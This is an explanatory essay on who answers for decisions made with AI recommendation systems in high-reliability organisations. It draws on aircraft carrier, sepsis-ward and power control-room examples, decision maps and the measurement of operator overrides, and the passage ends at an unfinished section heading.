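# Accountability for AI-assisted decisions in high-reliability organisations

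## Reliability, accountability and machine advice: the background

Accountability for AI-assisted decisions concerns who must explain and justify a decision, and to whom, when a person has acted on a machine's recommendation. The question matters most in high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. Air traffic control centres, nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers are the standard examples, and many hospitals try to work this way. These organisations increasingly use recommendation systems, software that ranks, flags or proposes actions for a person to accept or reject. That person, the operator, may be a pilot, controller, clinician or analyst.

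In an invented but ordinary case, a recommendation system on a surgical ward flags a patient at three in the morning as likely to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The nurse finds a fast pulse and low blood pressure and calls the doctor on duty, who orders antibiotics and a large volume of fluid. The patient has a failing heart, and the fluid makes it worse. Only the nurse and the doctor were at the bedside, and the record shows the decision as theirs, but other people also contributed to what happened. The supplier's engineers chose the past cases from which the software learned to recognise sepsis, and a hospital committee chose the score that triggers an alert. Somebody in the IT department left the cardiology notes out of the data feed. A manager gave the nurse nine patients that night, and whoever wrote the sepsis protocol allowed one hour between alert and treatment.

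### High-reliability organisations

Research on how such organisations avoid disaster began at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1984, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin began studying organisations that did hazardous work every day and had few accidents. They chose the Pacific Gas & Electric Company's electricity grid, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers.

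The carriers were the most puzzling of the three. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes ships with young, mostly inexperienced crews that were almost entirely replaced about every forty months. Nobody on board knew the content and order of every task needed to fly the aircraft safely. When the Navy tried to install a computer system called ZOG on the USS Carl Vinson, the plan required someone to enter nearly complete knowledge of how the ship worked, much of which existed only in the crew's practice. The researchers judged this close to impossible.

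In 1999 the organisation theorists Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld drew five principles from the case studies, which Weick and Sutcliffe later popularised among managers. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) restated the principles for organisations that use AI. The carrier study contains an example of each.

The first is preoccupation with failure. People in these organisations study errors and near misses closely, and they treat a quiet period as a sign that they may have stopped looking. The researchers described the Navy's written flight procedures as a book of historical errors that ruled out actions already known to end badly.

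The second is reluctance to simplify, which means that people keep several interpretations of an event alive and argue about them. Officers from many units settled the next day's flying programme through continual negotiation. Each resisted demands that would compromise his own unit's safety, and they went to a superior only when they could not agree.

Sensitivity to operations, the third principle, means that some people always know what is happening now. Up to a dozen people around the ship might be listening as crews set the arresting gear, the cables and engines that stop a landing aircraft. Experienced listeners paid little attention to the words but reacted at once to any departure from the routine.

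The fourth, commitment to resilience, is the practised ability to recover when something goes wrong. Most officers could do several jobs besides their own, so each task in the ship's combat centre had a backup on the carrier or elsewhere in the battle group.

Weick and Sutcliffe later called the fifth feature deference to expertise, meaning that decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem. Dietterich uses the older label, under-specification of structures. For example, the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck had the authority and the obligation to suspend flying if they saw danger. A superior might criticise the sailor's judgement afterwards, but nobody would punish the sailor for being wrong.

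It is harder to say how far these habits explain the safety record. By April 1987 the USS Enterprise had made 250,000 arrested landings, which took about a million separate settings of the gear, and no aircraft had been lost to a recorded setting error. Experienced deck officers and chiefs estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. But the Navy did not document errors that somebody caught in time, which is surprising for people preoccupied with failure, so nobody could say how often the cross-checks had been needed. The longer trend is just as ambiguous. Flight Safety Australia cites Navy figures of 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015, but early in that period the Navy also introduced angled decks, a new optical landing system and radar control of approaches.

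The Berkeley group had also picked its cases for their success, and it studied parts of organisations rather than whole ones. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later volume on the field, notes that flight operations are only one of an aircraft carrier's many tasks and may not represent the rest. The same caution applies to a hospital with excellent operating theatres but understaffed wards.

Dietterich argues that the people and the AI software together must meet the standard, and that organisations should not deploy the technology where they cannot. His example is face recognition by the police in South Wales. Over 15 deployments at public events, the system led officers to 234 people with outstanding warrants and produced 2,451 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alerts were wrong. Dietterich thinks a police force could tolerate that rate if staff checked each alarm and looked for patterns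 in the mistakes. An officer with the same software in a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, would not have time to do either.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow had reached a bleaker conclusion in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that in a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident that no one could have predicted. A system is interactively complex if its parts affect one another in ways that its operators can neither foresee nor readily understand at the time. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack in which to intervene. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

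Better management does not obviously help, because reducing one problem tends to worsen the other. As Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) summarise the dilemma in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, decentralising an organisation loosens the coupling but adds complexity, and centralising it does the reverse. High-reliability theorists reply that some organisations do both at once, centralising goals, training and culture while leaving decisions to the people on the spot. The carrier fits that description because it has a steep formal hierarchy but runs its flight deck with a nearly flat one.

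The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of close calls and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better, even though the absence of any accidental nuclear detonation or war had seemed to support high reliability theory. The finding matters for any organisation that cites its clean record as evidence of safety, because luck can produce the same record as good practice for a long time.

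Williams and Yampolskiy also report an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the theories by adding time. An organisation may begin with sound procedures and well-trained staff, then slide into what the researcher Scott Snook called practical drift, the "slow steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedure". High-reliability theory describes how organisations resist this drift. Normal accident theory describes what happens if they have drifted a long way and an emergency suddenly requires close coordination. On the sepsis ward, nurses might begin to clear alerts in batches because most turn out to be false, even though the protocol still requires them to assess each patient, and they might do this for two years without anything going wrong.

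Machine advice can worsen the problem Perrow described. Williams and Yampolskiy expect AI components to make systems harder for operators to understand, and so to increase normal accidents. They point out that conflicting readings from two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island left the operators more confused. Extra information therefore works as a safeguard only if operators can tell when not to trust it.

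The two schools are closer on accountability than their disagreement suggests, because neither gives an investigator much reason to begin with the last person who operated the controls. Perrow attributes the worst accidents to the design of the system. Rochlin and colleagues accept this in a note to the carrier study, saying that normal accidents are not primarily the result of individual misbehaviour or negligence, despite attempts to fix blame. Where they think accidents can be prevented, they credit the organisation for preventing them.

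### The coal-mining study

A third body of work explains why a new tool changes who does what, even when nobody intends it to. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, published a study of British coal mines that had mechanised. Under the older "hand-got" method, small groups of miners worked short stretches of coal and took part in the whole cycle of the work. They formed strong bonds, according to Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*. The mechanised "longwall" method put 40 to 50 men on one long face, divided them into three shifts and gave each man a narrow task. Contact between them became difficult, nobody could see the whole operation, and productivity fell despite the better machinery.

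This led to the idea of the sociotechnical system, which treats people, tools, rules and organisation as one whole. According to *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems*, its main design principle is that the social and technical parts depend on one another and must be "jointly optimised". A manager who buys the best machine and then fits the staff around it has optimised only the technical part.

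The mining research also bears on accountability. Trist and Bamforth used the phrase "responsible autonomy" for groups that regulated their own work, and Trist later compared mining methods and described self-regulating teams whose members shared equally in a common pay note. If such a team failed to produce coal, its members had to resolve the problem among themselves. Under the longwall system, a man could do his own task correctly and still leave the next shift with a face it could not work. The sepsis alert divides labour much as the longwall system did. Before the hospital bought it, one nurse noticed that a patient looked ill, judged how ill, and called for help. Now software detects possible illness, a committee has already set the threshold for an alert, and the nurse calls for help.

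### Responsibility, authority and accountability

The question "Who was responsible?" can mean several things. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart showed this in 1967 with a story about a sea captain, which the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reproduces. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Some people thought he was insane, but his doctors considered him responsible for his actions. "Responsible" refers first to the duties of a post, then to a cause, and then to a mental capacity. If a court had convicted him, it would have held him responsible in a further sense, liability to punishment.

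*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI. Its test for causal responsibility, the NESS test, is deliberately easy to meet. Something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The committee's threshold, the missing cardiology notes and the doctor's order can therefore all be causes of the patient's decline, and the test does not rank them. In this framework, causal responsibility is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility and legal liability.

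Authority, the recognised right to decide, stop or override, needs to be added to Hart's senses of responsibility because an organisation can give someone a duty without the right to carry it out. On the carrier, the sailor who had a duty to stop flight operations when he saw danger also had the authority to do so. In the table, the questions for causal responsibility, role responsibility and liability follow the plain wording in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on human-AI military teams. The right-hand column continues the invented case.

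| Term | Question | On the sepsis ward |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | What made this happen? | The threshold, the missing notes, the nurse's call and the doctor's order |
| Role responsibility | Whose duty was it to do something? | The nurse's, to assess the patient; the committee's, to review the threshold |
| Authority | Who had the right to decide, stop or override? | The doctor could refuse the treatment; neither clinician could change the threshold |
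| Liability | Who may face a legal penalty or have to pay? | Perhaps the hospital, the doctor or the supplier, depending on the law |
| Accountability | Who must explain, and to whom? | The nurse to a professional body; the hospital to a regulator or court |

The last row follows the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability more narrowly than everyday usage does. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a superior, a parliament, an auditor, a court or a professional tribunal. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum need not punish anyone, but some consequence must be possible, since otherwise the actor is merely supplying information. Bovens similarly excludes transparency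 from the definition, because publishing a document does not necessarily make anyone answer to a forum.

Explaining oneself matters apart from any penalty that may follow. The legal philosopher John Gardner argues in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (2008) that the most basic kind of responsibility is the ability to give reasons for one's actions, whether those reasons justify the actions or only excuse them. Machine advice makes this somewhat harder. The nurse can give good reasons for calling the doctor but may be unable to explain why the software scored this patient above the threshold, and any engineer who could explain it works for another company.

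Bovens identifies two further difficulties, both familiar in hospitals. One is the problem of many eyes, in which an actor answers to several forums that apply different standards. The other is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for it. Forums can address the second problem by holding to account the organisation, the person at the top, every member equally, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Bovens considers the last approach the fairest in principle, but it also requires the most evidence about who did what. Courts and administrative bodies often hold the organisation to account, whereas a medical disciplinary tribunal examines the individual doctor. Who is held accountable for an incident can therefore depend on which forum takes up the case.

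### Three forms of accountability transfer

Accountability transfer is a change, planned or not, in who answers for a decision once a machine helps to make it. The change can be an improvement, but the machine itself cannot be held to account. Porter and colleagues observe that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and they hold that such systems are not moral agents either, because AI systems cannot choose to act differently. Since a machine can have tasks but no duties, any accountability that one person loses must pass to other people or to an organisation, or else disappear.

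Accountability may fall on the operator. Suppose the hospital's policy calls the alert advisory and leaves every decision to the clinician's judgement. The nurse's formal position is unchanged, but in practice a nurse who used to answer for his or her own observations now also answers for catching the mistakes of software that nobody on the ward can inspect. Porter and colleagues offer criteria for judging such a duty: it should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the capabilities and support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. They give the example of designers unrealistically expecting a human driver to take over instantly from an autonomous vehicle. Taking a careful second look at every alert may also be unachievable for a nurse with nine patients.

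Accountability may instead move to the organisation or the supplier. If the hospital orders nurses to act on every alert, the committee that wrote the order and set the threshold becomes accountable for much of what the nurse used to answer for. That is often fairer, because the committee can change the threshold. A forum also no longer has to sort out individual contributions, but a careless individual may escape blame as a result. The law may not apply equally to every organisation. Bovens noted in 2007 that most European countries gave public bodies immunity from criminal penalties. A hospital's disciplinary panel also has no power to summon a supplier's engineers.

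Accountability may also end up with nobody. The nurse relied on the alert, the committee relied on the supplier's test results, and the supplier's contract left decisions about use to the hospital. Each of these accounts may be true. Sometimes the problem is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to meet the conditions of responsibility. Often, though, the committee members who chose the threshold have moved to other jobs, no minutes record their reasons, and no outside body has the standing to ask for them. Bovens writes of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions" in large organisations, and an alert threshold that nobody remembers choosing is an orphaned decision. Even if the hospital published every alert the system had ever raised, there would be no accountability for them on Bovens's definition unless someone were obliged to explain them to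 a body that could act on the explanation.

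## Tracing who decides in practice

Before anyone can say who should answer for the sepsis patient's treatment, somebody has to work out who decided what. A decision map does this for a single decision by listing the choices that led to the action and naming the person or group who made each one, including choices made months earlier. The hospital's written procedure is a useful starting point, but the map has to record what people actually did, even where that differed from the plan in the procedure.

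### Drawing the map

Cook and Woods, writing about error in medicine, place the people at the bedside or the control desk at the "sharp end" of the system. Regulators, administrators, nursing managers, insurers, designers and suppliers are at the "blunt end", and they influence safety through the constraints and resources that practitioners work with. *Perspectives on Human Error* quotes the psychologist James Reason, who thought that operators tend to be "the inheritors of system defects" rather than the main instigators of an accident.

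Six questions will usually bring both ends onto the map. The answers here come from the sepsis case.

- Who selected the data? The supplier's engineers chose the past cases, and somebody in IT left out the cardiology notes.
- Who set the threshold? A hospital committee did, before this patient arrived.
- Who ranked the options? The author of the protocol did, by putting fluids ahead of further tests.
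- Who fixed the time available? The protocol's author allowed an hour, but the manager who gave one nurse nine patients shortened it in practice.
- Who approved the action? The doctor did, after the nurse's call.
- Who could have stopped it? The doctor could have refused to order the fluid. The nurse could have questioned the order, if nurses on that ward do such things.

The people on such a list may not have made any obvious mistakes. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) cites an analysis of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers, the timetable and the running of the vessel. Each decision could look correct to the person who made it, but none of them knew how it might interact with the others. Tracing only the decisions made on the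 ship's bridge would have missed most of these.

Asking operators how they decide is necessary but not enough. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) warns that experts may be unable to describe the reasoning behind tasks they can perform. It is better to sit with operators while they handle several ordinary recommendations, and then ask about particular ones: what they looked at first, whom they rang, and what they would have needed to see to reject the recommendation.

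Written records need similar care. In the 1950s the sociologists Harold Garfinkel and Egon Bittner examined the files of a psychiatric clinic in California and found that most lacked information that seemed important. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022), in *Holding AI to Account*, retell the study to show that the gaps were not simply carelessness, because the files were adequate for staff who knew the patients, the colleagues who had written in them and the clinic's routines. Anyone who draws a decision map from a recommendation system's log alone lacks this kind of knowledge.

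Some of the duties on a map will rest on custom. In *Accountability of work activity in high-consequence work systems*, McCarthy, Healey and colleagues (1997) examined a radiology department and two aviation failures, and described accountability for work along four dimensions: explicit or implicit, global or local, stable or transient, and dependent or independent. They used these dimensions to identify conditions that leave a system vulnerable, such as deference, buck passing and complacency. Implicit duties deserve the most attention in mapping. If everyone assumes that a certain person checks the sensor readings but no rule requires it, the check may end when that person changes jobs.

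### Expertise and rank on aircraft carriers

On the carriers that Rochlin and colleagues studied, the people who made decisions were often not the ones formally responsible for them. A senior staff officer described the ship's several ways of organising as "overlays" on the official hierarchy, each in force at different times. Many officers changed roles repeatedly in a single day of flying. They had authority over the chief petty officers, who were senior enlisted specialists, but had to learn the details of the work from them. In the combat centre, relatively junior officers made crucial decisions while more senior people kept watch.

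In *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, Roberts, Stout and Halpern (1994) also found that the way people made decisions changed often, and that even men at the lowest levels could make important ones. They attributed the changes partly to features of the task, such as its technical complexity and the chance of a rare catastrophe, and partly to cognitive factors, including accountability.

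Roberts explains in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that in emergencies and at busy times, decisions moved to people with expertise, but during routine operations they followed the hierarchy. Managers left operational decisions to people close to the work, monitored them, and intervened only when they saw something about to go wrong.

Senior officers still expected to answer for the result. One carrier's commanding officer said that a hundred things outside his control could go wrong and wreck his career. A decision map needs separate entries for the person who decided and the person who answers for the result, because on a well-run ship they may be several ranks apart.

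The highest-ranking person is not always held accountable, however. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air 655, during a fight with gunboats. Ladkin (1997) recounts the case in a review of Rochlin's book *Trapped in the Net*. Junior officers advised the senior air-defence officer, who passed their advice to the captain. The captain relied on the people who seemed to know most, who were wrong, and decided to fire despite a stream of contrary evidence from the ship's electronics. The Navy attributed the misreading of the evidence to two relatively junior staff and decorated the captain.

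### When the apparent expert is software

A captain who doubts a junior officer's advice can at least ask about it. Procter and colleagues call this kind of answer a situated account, which a person gives to a particular colleague at a particular moment and can rephrase if the colleague looks puzzled. A formal account, such as a set of minutes or a script, stays much the same whoever reads it. Colleagues often need no explanation, because they share the same training and can see why an action makes sense. Procter and colleagues follow Garfinkel in calling this natural accountability.

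They observed breast cancer screening and meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment, and found that staff made themselves accountable to one another and to their organisations as part of their daily work. Explanations generated by software are usually closer to a formal account. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, and it looks the same to a new trainee as to a consultant. Clinicians must still justify their decisions to the hospital, using the software's explanation as material for their own.

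Language models have since removed part of this difficulty, because they can rephrase an explanation that a user does not understand. But the nurse on the sepsis ward would still need to know whether the new explanation correctly described how the software produced the score.

The time available matters as much as the explanation. Rochlin described air traffic controllers who hold a complete mental picture of the aircraft they are handling as "having the bubble". Controllers who lose the picture can stop departures or keep aircraft in holding patterns while they recover it. In *Little crashes lead to big crashes*, Leonard (1997) reports Rochlin's worry that the industry's plan to fly aircraft closer together would take this option away, because no controller could follow so much traffic without the automation. Rochlin called this loss of spare time "slack consumption". The controller would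 still have the formal authority to approve and stop, but whoever chose the new spacing would have removed much of the practical power to stop.

That prediction went untested for some time. Leveson and colleagues wrote in 2009 that air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years because nobody had managed to introduce new technology successfully and safely.

Ladkin doubts that technology explains as much as Rochlin believed. In 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner near Sakhalin with little more than radar and radio to guide them. Like the crew of the *Vincennes*, they rushed the identification and fitted the evidence to a belief they already held. The more advanced equipment on the *Vincennes* supplied better evidence, but the crew failed to use it. Someone mapping who made a decision should therefore not assume that everybody followed the software, because people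 sometimes ignore it and follow one another.

In some organisations nobody can question the software case by case. Salovaara, Lyytinen and Penttinen (2019), in *High Reliability in Digital Organizing*, studied F-Secure, a computer security company whose core operations are algorithmic. They use the term "frame problem" for such algorithms' inability to adapt to environments the developers did not have in mind. The company dealt with this by keeping the core automatic and adding a layer of attentive human work over it. A map of one routine decision in such a company might contain no human approval, and the people who mattered would be those who watched for situations the algorithms could not handle. This was a single exploratory case, and it may not carry over to hospitals, because a security company can probably correct a bad detection in its next update, while a doctor cannot easily remove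 fluid already given to a patient.

Dietterich proposes that AI systems should model both their own expertise and that of their operators, so that they can route each problem to the right person. Decisions would then move to the people with the relevant expertise, somewhat as they did on the carriers. The map would also need to show who designed the routing, whereas on the carriers people worked out for themselves whom to trust, often over months at sea.

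### Corrections that nobody records

Operators' work to keep a system's advice sensible is easy to overlook when tracing who decides. For example, a nurse who knows that one monitor reads high may take the pulse by hand and enter the correct figure. The software then produces a reasonable score, and in the log this looks like a success for the software.

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and operators quietly correct eight of the ten. A manager who looks only at outcomes sees 98 good results and may credit the software with all of them. If the manager then cuts so many operators that the rest have no time to check, the bad results could rise from two to ten.

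Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that this pattern is typical. In their view, the reliability of supposedly autonomous systems usually depends on data annotators, content moderators and junior operators, who may face liability even though their corrective work stays invisible. They also object to explaining a failure as "autonomous behavior", because that ends the inquiry before it reaches the people who defined the system's permissions, designed its training and authorised its use.

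Their essay asserts that the pattern is common but does not measure it. The carrier study gives some reason to take the claim seriously. Many people listened in to catch a wrong arresting-gear setting before it did harm, and a count of aircraft lost to such errors does not show how often the listeners had to step in. Operators can often describe their corrections if asked what they routinely fix or what they would warn a new colleague about.

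### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. An Air Force radar crew was in the air to keep track of the fighters and the helicopters. Scott Snook's study of the case produced the model of practical drift. Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019), in *HRO and RE*, count it among the important contributions from the debate between the high-reliability and normal-accident schools.

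Drift is hard to notice from inside a unit because each departure from the rule tends to make sense to the people making it. A unit drops a step that seems to waste time, nothing bad happens, and new members learn the shorter version as normal. Other units may still plan as if the step were in place. This becomes dangerous when one unit has to rely on another having followed the rule, as a fighter pilot may when judging whether an unknown aircraft is hostile.

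Leveson and colleagues describe a related hazard in which two people control the same process and each believes that the other is taking the necessary action. They cite a suggestion that accidents are most likely where control overlaps in this way. An investigator should therefore ask each unit separately how it carries out a shared step, and compare the answers with each other and with the manual. On the sepsis ward, the doctor might say that a nurse assesses every patient before calling, while the nurses say that at night they clear alerts in batches.

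### Should decisions move to the front line?

Leveson and colleagues think that high-reliability theorists trust the judgement of front-line workers too much. Operators have sometimes prevented an accident by ignoring a procedure, but they have also frequently caused losses by doing so. People can usually tell the two cases apart only in hindsight. The sailor who may halt a landing is a special case, because the sailor can move the system only towards a state that is nearly always safe. The sea around a carrier also contains little other traffic.

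At busy airports, pilots have abandoned a landing for good reasons and then come too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Leveson and colleagues would still let pilots decide when to abandon a landing. But because a pilot cannot see the whole pattern of traffic, only the people who design the runways and procedures can make that decision safe.

They also argue that both schools confuse reliability with safety. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although every component worked as specified. Its legs produced a normal burst of false signals as they unfolded, the software treated the signals as a landing, and the engines shut down too early. The designers had not accounted for this interaction. A recommendation system and its operator could fail in the same way, even if the software scored the data it received correctly and the operator followed the protocol exactly.

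Their last objection is that the famous cases were unusually favourable. The organisations had nearly complete technical knowledge, stable technology and, in peacetime, few goals that conflicted with safety. A new recommendation system reduces that stability. *Digital transformation in high-reliability organizations*, a long-term study of a major European utility, found tension between the company's efforts to transform and its need to keep operations reliable.

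High-reliability researchers have a partial reply. Haavik and colleagues summarise the field's position as a claim that organisations can switch between central and local control as conditions require, and Roberts describes the carriers in the same way. On this view, the front line does not simply take over. The carrier study also describes more conflict between goals than Leveson and colleagues acknowledge. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's preparation for deployment, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, with visibly higher risks to people and equipment. Roberts concedes, however, that most research in the field still begins by picking organisations that the researchers already believe to be reliable.

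*The Safety Leadership Paradox* (Cowley and Denyer, 2016) treats operational discipline and skilled improvisation as a tension that leaders have to balance. That seems right, but it does not answer the objection that switching control to the operator helps only if the operator can see enough to use it well. A decision map should therefore record, for each person who can stop an action, what that person could have known and whether stopping would have been safe. On the sepsis ward, stopping might not have been safe, because a delay in treating sepsis can kill.

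### A map for one control-room recommendation

In this invented case, one of the two power lines into a town is out for repair on a hot afternoon. At 17:40, software in the regional electricity control room predicts that the other line will exceed its temperature limit in 15 minutes. It ranks three responses: generating more power inside the town and less outside it, switching some of the flow to another route, and disconnecting customers.

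The operator knows that a current sensor on the line often reads high, and rings the substation. A technician there reads a lower figure from a meter, and the operator types it in. The software produces the same ranking but now proposes a smaller change in generation. The operator accepts it at 17:49.

| Part of the decision | Written procedure | What happened | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
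| Selecting the data | The software uses live sensor readings | The operator replaced one reading after a phone call | The maintenance manager, by repairing the sensor |
| Setting the threshold | Engineering sets the line's temperature limit | An engineer, now retired, set it nine years ago and assumed a light wind | The head of engineering |
| Ranking the options | The software puts the safest option first | The supplier's default settings put the cheapest workable option first | The supplier, if the company asks |
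| Fixing the time | The operator has 15 minutes | The phone call and correction used nine, leaving six | The control-room manager, by asking for earlier warnings |
| Approving | The operator proposes and the supervisor confirms | The operator acted alone under a standing verbal permission | The control-room manager |
| Stopping | The operator or supervisor may reject the advice | The operator could choose another option, but doing nothing risked losing the line; the power station could also refuse | The control-room manager and the power station |
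| Answering for the result | The shift supervisor | The supervisor, who was dealing with another alarm and never saw the recommendation | The director of operations |

The software's log covers only the last few seconds of these events, when the operator accepted the top-ranked option at 17:49. An hour or two of conversation with the shift would uncover the sensor, the phone call and the supervisor's standing permission. The temperature limit would probably take longer to trace, because the staff have come to think of it as a physical property of the line rather than somebody's decision. It is still worth tracing, because if there was less wind that afternoon than the retired engineer had assumed, the line could have overheated even though everyone in the control room kept it within the limit.

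## Measuring what the operator's check adds

The control-room operator who rang the substation improved on the software's first proposal. A colleague who trusted the faulty sensor would have accepted it unchanged, and the log would have recorded a human approval in both cases. To measure the value of these approvals, an organisation has to count how many wrong recommendations its operators correct and how many good ones they make worse.

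### Why people check machines badly

Psychologists described the difficulty long before hospitals had machine learning. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process plants, where computers had taken over routine control and a person watched for trouble. Designers who considered operators unreliable automated whatever they could, leaving operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Operators also had to monitor the automation. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that when little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching it for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

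An attentive operator may still be unable to tell good advice from bad. A company often installs a computer because it makes some decisions better than people do, then asks a person to judge whether those decisions are acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge concluded. That is true of an operator who has only the computer's information and uses it less well than the computer does. The control-room operator was in a better position to judge because they knew that the sensor often read high and could call a technician.

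Knowledge of this kind fades without use. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. A hospital could face the same problem with nurses who trained after it introduced the sepsis alert.

Operators' checks tend to fail because of automation complacency or automation bias. Automation complacency means that operators stop looking because the system usually works. For example, a nurse may stop looking in on patients unless the software raises an alert. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite evidence to the contrary. For example, a nurse may see that a patient is grey and confused but do nothing because the software has raised no alert.

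Zerilli and colleagues later called the wider difficulty "the control problem". As Ji (2026) summarises their point in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, people can rely too heavily on an algorithm and exercise less judgement of their own even when they keep the formal authority to decide. Very good but imperfect systems are especially troublesome, because operators who rarely see a mistake have little reason to look for one.

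Some operators distrust the machine. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant whose operators went back to manual control at night unless a manager was there. She also cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse. The operators kept making the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work.

### Does a human check multiply reliability?

Hazardous industries have long tried to estimate how likely a person is to fail at a given task, but *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) finds that good data are scarce and that analysts still depend on expert judgement. Analysts who have one failure rate for the person and another for the machine may be tempted to multiply them.

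In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) defends the use of imperfect AI in laboratories. Researchers had tested AI models on laboratory safety and judged them unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour replies that a model which misses 30% of hazards can still help a person who misses 20%. Out of 100 hazards, the AI misses 30. If the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the person misses a fifth of those 30, so both miss only 6.

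If the person instead misses 60% of the hazards that the AI missed, 18 of the 100 get past both, three times as many as before. The person working alone would have missed 20, so the AI has removed very little of the risk.

Automation bias is one reason to expect the worse figure, because a person may take the absence of an alert to mean that all is well. Another is that some hazards are hard for anyone to spot, or don't show up in the information that the person and the AI are both using. On the sepsis ward, the software had no cardiology notes. A doctor who looked only at the screen displaying the software's data would miss the failing heart for the same reason, even without deferring to the software.

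Radpour accepts that uncritical deference is the most dangerous case, but expects human and AI errors to stay largely uncorrelated where AI acts as an adviser or auditor. This seems plausible if the person inspects the laboratory before reading the AI's list, but less so in a hospital or control room where the recommendation comes first and the person then approves it. Radpour also applies the calculation to a tired researcher on a night shift, who catches only half of the hazards, and gets a joint miss rate of 15%. But a tired researcher may also be more inclined to take the AI's word, in which case multiplying the two miss rates no longer gives the joint rate.

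The calculation also assumes that people act on every correct warning. In the independent case, the AI warns of 14 hazards that the person would have missed. If the person dismisses half of those warnings as false alarms, the number of missed hazards rises from 6 to 13.

Real teams of people and AI can still do much better than people alone. Radpour cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. But more than half of the errors remained, and without the AI's own error rate, these figures don't show whether the clinicians' mistakes were independent of the AI's. To find out, an organisation has to take the cases its software got wrong and count how many the operators also missed. These cases need a separate count because operators could miss most of them and still have an excellent average over all cases.

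### Why agreement rates mislead

Counting how often operators accept the software's advice is much easier than measuring what their check adds. But a manager cannot safely conclude from a high agreement rate either that operators are approving everything without thought or that the software is good. In the following invented example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and two operators each override 30 of the 1,000.

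| Who checks | Overrides | Wrong advice corrected | Good advice spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Operator A | 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Operator B | 30 | 28 | 2 | 24 |

Operators A and B both agree with the software 97% of the time. B removes more than half of the errors, while A leaves more errors than the software would have made alone.

Ten of the 30 recommendations A overrode were wrong. Someone who picked 30 at random would find one or two wrong ones on average, so A is not careless. But A's overrides are right only one time in three, and an operator must be right in more than half of them to reduce the number of errors. That becomes harder as the software improves and wrong recommendations become rarer.

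The count treats all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are. If A's 20 spoiled recommendations led only to some unnecessary blood tests, and each of the ten corrections saved a patient from an untreated infection, A's check would benefit the hospital. In this example, A does more good than harm if a correction prevents, on average, more than twice the harm that a spoiled recommendation causes. The table also leaves out overrides that replace one wrong action with another, which can happen whenever there are more than two options.

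It is hard to find out which recommendations were wrong. Outcomes help, but treatment changes them, so a patient who recovers after antibiotics may or may not have had sepsis. Experts can review a sample of cases without seeing the software's advice. An organisation can also insert recommendations it knows are wrong and see whether operators catch them, which is called a seeded-error test. However, Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if somebody artificially raised its failure rate.

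### How much of the action depends on the operator

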